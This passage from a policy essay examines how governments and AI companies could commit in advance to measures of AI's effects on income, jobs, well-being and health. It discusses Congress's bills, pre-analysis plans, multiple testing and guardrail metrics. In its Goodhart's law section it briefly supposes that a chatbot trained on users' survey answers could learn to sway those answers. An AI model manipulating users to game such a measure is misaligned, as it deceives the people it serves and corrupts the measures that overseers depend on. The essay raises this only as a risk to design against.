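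OpenAI's summary gives no indicator or number. ylhtools' *Policy Analysis*, a self-published critique, points out that OpenAI does not specify who would define the metrics. The proposal is closer to an argument for having triggers than to a specific trigger. OpenAI also left open how its proposed public wealth fund would be financed.

The phrase "AI-driven" would also require someone to decide how much of the disruption AI had caused. In the Stanford payroll study, whether the gap in young workers' employment growth crossed a 10-point threshold would have depended on whether the researchers adjusted for education. An ordinary unemployment trigger avoids this dispute because it fires whatever the cause.

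The same issue arises in deciding who gets help. OpenAI mentions assistance for "industry-specific displacement", which Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* compares to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct programme for workers who lost jobs because of trade. The think tank argues that the programme's restrictive eligibility rules let workers down and that Congress should not repeat them. *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, an economist's article in The Argument, makes a similar case for strengthening unemployment insurance for everyone. It recalls Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion a decade ago that nobody should train as a radiologist. If Congress had subsidised radiologists then, the money would have gone to a profession that is now in greater demand than ever.

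That argument is strong while people who lose one job can find another. It is weaker if they can't, because unemployment insurance pays a share of someone's old wage for a limited time. Anthropic suggests that benefits should move toward a common minimum if displacement lasts for years, since paying people according to what they used to earn becomes harder to justify.

### The AI Dividend and the bills in Congress

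Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, proposed an "AI Dividend" in April 2026 while running for the House of Representatives as a Democrat. The government would pay Americans directly if AI displaced many workers. The money would come from a tax on AI use, stakes in AI companies, and changes to tax rules that currently favour investment in AI over jobs. Bores compared the plan to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down (Axios, *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*, 2026).

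Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* lists the triggers as a sustained fall in labour force participation, falling or squeezed wages in affected sectors, or rapid AI-driven productivity growth without matching job growth. These triggers would catch several cases that the unemployment rate misses. The participation trigger would respond to the five people who stopped looking for work in the invented economy, and the wage trigger would respond to the flexible-wage scenario of Korinek and colleagues. But the list gives no numerical thresholds, and applying the terms "affected sectors" and "AI-driven" would again require working out which changes AI caused.

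Payments can also change the indicator that triggers them. If a dividend reduced employment as the OpenResearch payments did, it could keep labor force participation low enough for the payments to continue after the effect of AI had passed. A designer could avoid this by paying for a fixed period or by using a different indicator to end the payments.

The opposite could happen under the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Greg Casar introduced in August. The bill would tax large AI companies to pay for public jobs in areas such as housing and childcare, and raise the tax rate if unemployment rose (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). If the rate also came down when unemployment fell, the programme would have less money for wages as it hired more people.

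Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, from October, builds on the 2025 unemployment insurance bill. Benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5 percent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes two further programmes. A jobseeker's allowance would cover people outside the regular system, including gig workers, and "Transition Wages" would support workers displaced by AI while they retrain.

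The allowance would probably be more useful than Transition Wages to young people who have never been hired, and who generally cannot claim regular benefits. The 2025 version paid $250 a week for 26 weeks, and new entrants to the labour force could claim it without any threshold being crossed. Transition Wages would require someone to decide whether AI had caused a particular layoff, as Trade Adjustment Assistance did for layoffs linked to imports.

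The Senate Finance Committee's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) gives states until January 2028 to meet several of the new minimum standards. Blake reported that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled committee. Democrats have since won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature.

*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, counts six bills on AI and jobs between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of their provisions would improve measurement or fund training. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and whether training schemes could grow quickly enough in a severe shock. It recommends policies that governments can scale up or down as AI's effects become clear.

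The bipartisan AI Workforce PREPARE Act would improve the statistics the most. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), it would add questions about AI to federal surveys, set up a research hub in the Labor Department, track how workers move between affected jobs, and require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. The disclosure rule would not reveal slower hiring, the change that payroll records show most clearly.

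At a Senate hearing in July, the economist Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center asked for occupations to be added to the wage records that employers already file, and for surveys of firms' AI use to be linked to the firms' actual hiring and pay. The bill's description mentions neither proposal, and both would bring American data closer to Denmark's. Ken Clark, who runs a workforce organisation in Indianapolis, told the senators that the greatest long-term risk was the loss of the career paths on which people gain experience. Unemployment figures would not measure this loss of options.

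Some proposals have no trigger. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would create an industry-funded "AI Horizon Fund" for training and worker support, according to endorsements collected by his office (*Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50 percent stakes in large AI companies and pay Americans a 5 percent annual dividend (Axios, *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan*, 2026). Such a dividend would share the gains without requiring proof of harm or agreement on a threshold, but it would commit the government to a very large intervention before any serious job losses had appeared.

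### Which outcomes the proposals measure

| Proposal | Income and consumption | Employment | Well-being, capabilities and health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Wages and labour share, to watch | Unemployment as the trigger; participation and underemployment, to watch | None |
| OpenAI's safety nets | None named | Unnamed measures of displacement | None named |
| AI Dividend | Wages in affected sectors | Participation; productivity growth without job growth | None |
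| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | None | Unemployment | None |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | None | Unemployment | None |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | None | AI use, job moves and layoffs, as data only | None |

Of the proposed triggers, underemployment comes closest to measuring capabilities, since it counts people who want more work than they can get. Leaving out health and reported happiness is reasonable, because the damage from layoffs can take decades to show up in death rates, and a change in average life satisfaction could be due to the wording of a survey.

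Leaving measures of wellbeing off the list of signals to watch is hard to justify. Anthropic writes that the goal should be "a society where people can live well", but every indicator it lists describes the labour market or the division of income. A country's people could become lonelier or die younger while unemployment stayed at 5 percent and the labour share held steady, and none of Anthropic's indicators would change.

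### What the companies promise to do themselves

Nearly everything in the two companies' documents is advice to governments. Anthropic's own commitments are $200 million for research on economic policies and $150 million for a fellowship programme for people early in their careers. It says it is willing to help fund the responses it recommends and to pay its "fair share", but gives no formula for that share. It describes its commitment as a narrow one, to be specific about its proposals, fund research into whether they work, and revise them.

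In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI offered research grants and fellowships of up to $100,000, up to $1 million in credits for using its models, and discussions at a workshop in Washington. By June it had received more than 400 responses and stopped taking submissions. Salvaggio (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* that OpenAI published the paper as it faced growing competition and prepared to sell shares to the public.

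None of these sums depends on an outcome measure. Anthropic's $350 million would be the same whether unemployment was 4 percent or 14 percent. Anthropic has also asked governments to require AI companies, including itself, to report how their products affect workers, though it already publishes data on how people use Claude at work.

Anthropic's reason for not slowing the rollout of AI by itself is that a firm acting alone would lose the market to its competitors. It therefore supports rules that apply to every firm if unemployment reaches the 10 percent tier. The competition argument is reasonable against slowing down alone but much weaker against committing money alone. A company could promise now to pay a fixed share of its revenue into a public fund if unemployment stayed above 10 percent for six months. The promise would cost nothing unless that happened, and even then the company would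 not have to withdraw any product.

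## How to fix the measures in advance

A trigger uses one number, chosen before anyone knows how it will move, but a verdict on whether AI benefited people draws on many. Someone who picks among them after seeing the results can usually support either answer. Researchers who run trials have the same problem and address it with pre-analysis plans. Most of that approach would work for AI, but trials also have a control group, and when a technology reaches everyone, nobody is left to form one.

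### Two opposite stories about the same villages

After Sierra Leone's civil war ended in 2002, its government and the World Bank ran a village development project called GoBifo ("Move Forward" in Krio). Each village got $4,667, about $100 per household, for things like latrines, schools and small businesses. Women and adults under 35 had to help run the projects. The organisers hoped this would make village life more democratic in general.

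Casey, Glennerster and Miguel's *Reshaping Institutions* followed 236 villages from 2005 to 2009, after a lottery decided which would take part in a project. It measured 334 outcomes. The project villages ended up with better facilities and more trade. But the average effect on the outcomes that tested whether villages made decisions differently was 0.03 SD, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers then showed what they could have claimed by reporting only some of those outcomes.

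| Story | Outcome | Other villages | Effect of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| It weakened local democracy | Village could still produce a tarpaulin the researchers had given it | 84% | −12 points |
| It weakened local democracy | Voted in the 2008 local election | 85% | −4 points |
| It weakened local democracy | Wanted to join the village committee | 36% | −4 points |
| It strengthened local democracy | Someone took minutes at the last community meeting | 30% | +14 points |
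| It strengthened local democracy | Belonged to a women's group | 24% | +6 points |
| It strengthened local democracy | Could name the year of the next general election | 19% | +4 points |

Every effect in the table is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Researchers who reported only the first three rows could have concluded that years of compulsory meetings put villagers off politics. Researchers who reported only the last three could have concluded that the project taught villagers to run their affairs openly. Casey and colleagues think both conclusions are wrong.

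The researchers committed to their measures in two steps. In October 2005, before the lottery, they agreed on a list of objectives with the project's managers. In August 2009, before analysing the final survey, they filed the exact outcomes and methods in an archive. The 2005 agreement also bound the managers, who might otherwise have responded to disappointing results by saying they had been aiming at something else. Governments and AI companies will be tempted to do the same. If a government promises that AI will raise wages and wages then fall, its ministers can say that the goal was always cheaper services.

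### Twenty outcomes and one false alarm

Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one that large no more than 5 percent of the time. An outcome that AI has not touched therefore has a 5 percent chance of appearing to have changed. For 20 such outcomes, the chance that at least one appears to have changed is

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64, or 64 percent.

If a treatment does nothing, testing two outcomes at the usual 5 percent threshold gives about a 10 percent chance of at least one false alarm, according to American guidance on drug trials reported by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Olken (2015), in *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*, imagines a nefarious researcher with 100 variables and an experiment that did nothing. On average, five of the variables will appear to show an effect. The 10 percent figure assumes that the outcomes are unrelated.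 If they tend to move together, the chance of at least one false alarm is lower, but false alarms also come in clusters that look convincing.

The simplest protection is to name one primary outcome and base the verdict on it. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* makes primary endpoints the basis for concluding that a drug trial met its objectives. Secondary endpoints can add detail, but they can't make a trial successful if its primary endpoint failed.

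Researchers who need several outcomes can instead require stronger evidence for each. The crudest correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of outcomes. With 20 outcomes, each has to pass at 0.25 percent, which brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5 percent. But for a study to keep an 80 percent chance of finding an effect, either the effect must be about 38 percent larger or the study must be nearly twice as big.

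A summary index reduces this problem by cutting the number of tests. Casey and colleagues flipped outcomes where needed so that higher always meant better, converted them into standard deviation units, and averaged related ones into 12 indices. They then corrected for testing 12 indices. Before this correction, chance would produce a result like the one for participation in local government 4.5 percent of the time, which is within the usual 5 percent threshold. After the correction, the figure was 31.5 percent.

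Even when the outcomes are fixed in advance, researchers who can move them between indices after seeing the data can get the result they want, so the plan has to fix the groups too. An index also averages out gains that differ from person to person, as became clear in the debate over the American cash trials.

### Whether plans block discovery

Some of the economists who did most to spread pre-analysis plans now worry about them. In *In Praise of Moderation*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2020) point out that nobody can foresee everything that will happen in a long field experiment. Writing out all the possibilities takes time when researchers need to be testing their questionnaires. If journals discount findings that weren't in the plan, researchers stop looking for unexpected results or don't run the experiment.

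They propose keeping the plan short and treating it as a record of intentions. Researchers would publish a separate report that fills in the planned results, and then write the paper however they think best. Casey and colleagues reached a similar compromise from experience. Their first survey asked villagers how they would spend a grant but didn't include business training as an option. Villages turned out to want it, so the researchers added it later. They allowed such changes only if they documented each one, and they never dropped an original hypothesis.

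There is some evidence that detailed plans reduce p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until the result becomes significant. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined almost 16,000 test results from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Registering a trial publicly did not seem to reduce p-hacking by itself, but trials registered with a pre-analysis plan had less of it. Researchers who write plans may be more careful anyway, so the plans may not explain the whole difference.

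The objection about lost discoveries is weaker for AI than for most research. Banerjee and colleagues think a detailed plan is most valuable when someone involved has a large stake in the result, and an AI company funding a study of whether AI is good for people is a very clear case. *Pre-analysis Plans Have Limited Upside, Especially Where Replications Are Feasible* adds, in its title, that plans help less when others can repeat the experiment. Repeating an experiment will expose a fluke without any plan, but nobody can rerun the arrival of transformative AI.

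### Judging a change that reaches everyone

Researchers can fix an analysis plan in advance even when they can't assign people to groups at random. Casey and colleagues believe the first such plan in economics was David Neumark's, for a study of the minimum wage. Earlier studies had given results that seemed to depend on who wrote them, so he specified how he would analyse the American increases of 1996 and 1997 before the data existed. Minimum wages rise in some places and not in others, which gives researchers a comparison. A comparison is harder to find for AI, because it reaches everyone within a few years, including people who never use it, through prices, employers and competitors.

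When there is no control group, one substitute is to compare places that adopt AI early with places that adopt it late, which is called a staggered adoption design. Suppose unemployment starts at 5 percent in two regions, North and South. Employers in the North adopt AI in 2027 and those in the South in 2030. By 2029 unemployment is 8 percent in the North and 6 percent in the South. The South's rise of one point is the best guess at how much unemployment would have risen in the North without AI, so the estimated effect of AI is two points.

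That estimate is wrong if AI also affected the South. If half a point of the South's rise came from southern firms losing customers to northern ones that used AI, then AI's effect on the North was 2.5 points, and the South was harmed too. Like the comparison of American areas after NAFTA, the method also misses anything that happens everywhere at once, such as a new drug that cuts deaths in both regions. From 2030 onwards, no late adopter is left to compare with.

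Early adopters are also unusual places, often cities full of software firms. An analyst can reduce this problem by comparing each early adopter with a weighted mix of slower adopters whose jobs and wages moved in step with its own for ten years before adoption. The analyst still has many choices to make, including the regions, the measure of exposure to AI and the starting date. In the Stanford payroll study, the estimated gap for young workers ranged from 8 to 18 points depending on the adjustments. A plan should therefore fix these choices in advance, or at least the procedure for making them.

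Governments could also create their own lotteries. If a labour ministry plans to put an AI adviser into every job centre, it can draw lots for the order and compare the centres that get it first with those still waiting. *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, reports that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, would like AI companies to run such trials on the tools they give their own staff. These lotteries give clear evidence about one service but very little about the whole economy.

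### Forecasts as a baseline

Recorded forecasts can help measure effects that reach everyone at once. If people with good track records write down what they expect to happen without AI, the gap between their forecast and the actual outcome is a rough estimate of AI's effect.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) contains the best set of forecasts so far. According to Wladawsky-Berger, the survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 leading economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record of prediction) and 401 members of the public. They forecast American growth, labour force participation and inequality for 2030 and 2050, overall and under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

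If progress is rapid, the experts expect participation to fall from 62 percent of adults to 55 percent by 2050. They attribute about half of the drop to AI, so without AI they would expect a rate of about 58.5 percent. If the actual rate in 2050 is 57 percent, an evaluator who compares it with today's rate would attribute a loss of five points to AI, while one who uses the recorded baseline of 58.5 percent would attribute a loss of about 1.5 points.

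A panel meant to supply a counterfactual should be asked directly about a world in which AI stopped improving. The typical respondent in every group expected annual growth of 2.5 percent by 2030, against official and private baselines of about 2.0 percent. That forecast already includes the AI progress they expected, so growth of 2.5 percent would mean that AI had about the effect they predicted, not that it had none. Even in the slow scenario, which is closer to a world without AI, AI handles half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.

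Forecasts have other weaknesses. A war or a pandemic would move the economy away from any baseline for reasons unrelated to AI. Experts also disagree. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes was about the economic effects of very capable AI rather than how soon it would arrive. The record should therefore include the range of forecasts as well as the median. All of these forecasts are economic, so they provide no baseline for judging changes in loneliness or life satisfaction.

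The Forecasting Research Institute, which worked on the survey, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks 100 to 200 experts and superforecasters for predictions over six months to five years. The institute could add questions on health and well-being at little cost, but it would need to word them carefully. After readers of its *Introducing LEAP* found an error in how it had framed one survey question, the institute revised the report.

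Comparing regions misses any effect AI has equally in all of them, and comparing outcomes with a forecast can't separate AI's effects from those of other unexpected events. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, a plan that commits to both gives more information than a plan that commits to only one. If their estimates agree, they are probably about right.

### When a measure becomes a target

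Fixing a measure in advance gives people time to game it. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target, because they find ways to change the number without improving what it was meant to measure.

Managers at Wells Fargo, an American bank, treated the number of products each customer held as a sign of strong relationships and set staff demanding sales targets. Employees responded by opening accounts in customers' names without asking them, which raised the number but damaged the relationships it was supposed to represent. In 2016 the authorities fined the bank $185 million over roughly two million accounts and card applications that customers may not have authorised.

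Research has a milder version of this problem. The 5 percent threshold began as a check on chance, but Banerjee and colleagues cite an estimate that results that pass it are 30 times as likely to be published. Researchers who p-hack are responding to that incentive, often without meaning to cheat.

A government under pressure over AI and jobs could lower the unemployment rate by moving people onto disability benefits. A company that promised to raise its users' life satisfaction could influence that measure through its product, which talks to those users every day. If it trained a chatbot on their survey answers, the chatbot might learn to influence the answers, even if no one at the company intended it. Kirk and colleagues' trial gives some reason to worry, since the warmer chatbots were more engaging but did no more for general well-being.

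Pairing measures makes gaming harder. A government can lower unemployment by moving people onto disability benefits, but this also lowers workforce participation, so it gains little if it has committed to both measures. It also helps if the people who collect the data have nothing to gain from the result. An indicator is least likely to be gamed when it has no consequences, but a commitment without consequences achieves little, so some gaming is worth accepting.

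### Three rules, one economy

Once the measures are fixed, someone still has to combine them. In the invented economy of 100 adults, output per head rose by 30 percent and the death rate fell by 3.3 percent. Median income fell by 5 percent, employment by 10 percent, and the share of people able to leave a bad job by 8.6 percent. Life satisfaction didn't change. Each weighted sum below is an equally weighted average of the percentage changes in five measures, one from each family.

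| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One headline number: output per head | +30% | Better |
| One headline number: median income | −5% | Worse |
| One headline number: life satisfaction | 0 | No change |
| Weighted sum, with output as the income measure | +3.0% | Better |
| Weighted sum, with median income instead | −4.0% | Worse |
| No measure may fall | Three of the six fell | Worse |

**A headline number** is easy to understand and hard to fudge. Voters can check it without trusting a statistician, and using only one number avoids the problem of multiple tests. But the conclusion depends on which number is chosen, and here three defensible choices lead to three different conclusions.

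**A weighted sum** lets large gains make up for small losses, which is how most people treat decisions in their own lives. It also forces whoever writes it to state the trade-offs. But a small change in the weights can change the result. The invented economy comes out better off if output gets a weight of more than about 11 percent and the other four measures share the rest equally. Each method for setting weights has its own problems, and it is debatable whether percentage changes are a good common unit.

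**A rule that no measure may fall** protects people whose losses an average would hide, and it encourages compensating them. In the invented economy, the ten winners gained 3,360 in total and the other ninety people lost 360, so a tax of about 11 percent on the winners' gains would restore the others' incomes. The tax would restore median income but not employment or the ability to leave a bad job, so the verdict under the rule would still be "worse".

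Applied literally, the rule would reject almost any large change, including many that people were glad of afterwards. It would also reject some changes by chance. If five measures have not really changed, and each is equally likely to tick up or down, the chance that at least one falls is 97 percent. Counting only statistically significant falls cuts this to 23 percent, but with the 31 indicators on the United Nations dashboard the chance would still be 80 percent, assuming the indicators are unrelated.

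For tests of product changes, Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* separates success metrics, which a change is supposed to improve, from guardrail metrics, which it must not make worse. The paper observes that the usual corrections for multiple tests assume a company will go ahead with a change if any metric improves, which is a poor rule when metrics conflict.

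A guardrail requires evidence that a measure has not fallen by more than a margin fixed beforehand. These guardrails need no correction for multiple tests, according to *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024). A harmful change must pass every guardrail to be approved, so each extra one makes a mistaken approval less likely. The FDA has a similar category, co-primary endpoints, for diseases where a drug must show an effect on each of several endpoints.

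Each added guardrail makes it more likely that a good change will be rejected. If a harmless change has a 90 percent chance of passing each guardrail, it has only a 59 percent chance of passing five independent ones. Narrow margins also require large surveys. To have an 80 percent chance of showing that average life satisfaction had not fallen by more than 0.1 points, when it had not fallen at all, a government would need about 5,000 respondents in each of the two years it compared.

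The invented economy fails immediately if median income is the success metric. If the metric is output, it passes only if the margins allow employment and the ability to leave a bad job to fall by six points each. Few governments would dare to publish margins that wide beforehand, which is a good reason to make them publish their margins in advance.

### Who could commit to which measure

The table gives one or two statistics for each family that a government could realistically publish.

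| Family | Statistic | Source | Delay | Main way it misleads | Who could commit to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and consumption | Median household income after taxes and benefits | Household income survey | Up to a year or so | Leaves out free services and any loss of options | Government |
| Employment | Underemployment, with participation | Monthly household survey | Weeks | Misses pay cuts and is too noisy for small groups | Government, with payroll firms supplying detail |
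| Subjective well-being | Life satisfaction, with the share of people at each score | Large official survey | Months | People may rescale their answers | Statistical office, with money from developers |
| Capabilities | Share who could leave a bad job without hardship | New question in an existing survey | About a year | People who have adapted may misjudge their options | Statistical office |
| Health | Death rate from all causes, by age and region | Death registrations | Months, but decades for the effects of job loss | Can fall in a recession | Government |

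AI developers should not report any of these statistics about themselves. But they have records, which governments lack, of who uses AI and for what. They could publish this data by occupation and region, in groups large enough to protect individual users' privacy, so that researchers could compare heavy and light users without guessing at their exposure to AI.

Publication dates should be fixed in advance, as well as the measures. Cotra objects that AI companies choose when to announce their models' test scores, usually at a product launch, and wants them to publish their best internal scores on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months. A fixed schedule would also suit usage data, since a company that chooses when to publish can wait for a good quarter.

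Companies will object that rivals could learn from such data. Cotra discusses two ways around this. A third party could publish only an industry total, but there are so few leading companies that people could guess which one caused a change. A government agency could collect the figures in confidence, but Cotra doubts that a small agency with too few technical staff could interpret them quickly enough, and prefers public disclosure. Cotra had capabilities and productivity in mind, but the argument for disclosure is at least as strong for jobs, where outside economists have repeatedly disputed and improved each other's methods.

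Developers could also pay for surveys of life satisfaction, loneliness and job options, which governments run too rarely or on too few people. Because whoever pays for a survey can influence it, the money should go into a common fund, and a statistical office or university should choose the questions and file the plan before any company sees an answer. A critic could say, with some justification, that this asks too little of developers, because they would supply data and money while others answered for the results. But a company that grades itself has an incentive to choose flattering measures, and it can still accept responsibility by promising money if an official indicator crosses a threshold.

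Governments would be responsible for the verdict. An invented example shows how short a usable commitment could be.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Median household income after taxes and benefits in 2030, adjusted for inflation |
| Baseline | The middle forecast, recorded by an independent panel before July 2027, for a world in which AI stops improving |
| Second check | Early- and late-adopting regions, listed by name in the plan |
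| Guardrails | Underemployment no more than 1 point above its baseline; life satisfaction no more than 0.1 points below; death rate no more than 1% above |
| Publication | By the end of 2031, whatever the results |
| Revision | New measures may join the list, with a date and a reason; no original measure may leave it |
| Changes to a survey | The old and new versions run side by side for two years |

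Governments have a stake in the result too. A minister who has subsidised data centres will not want to hear that they made people poorer, and a later government can drop the plan, as a later New Zealand government dropped the name "Wellbeing Budget". It would be better for a legally independent statistical office to write the plan than a ministry. If the office filed it in a public archive with a date stamp, as Casey and colleagues did, a government could still abandon the plan, but the public would be able to see what it had abandoned.

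A difficult objection to fixing measures in advance is that nobody in 2027 can know what will matter in 2035. A measure of digital skills may mean little by then, and there may be no statistic for some important change. It helps to let people add measures to the list but not remove them, though a growing list will eventually produce more false alarms. The plan should therefore say that results from measures added later can be reported to the public but cannot change the verdict on the original outcomes.
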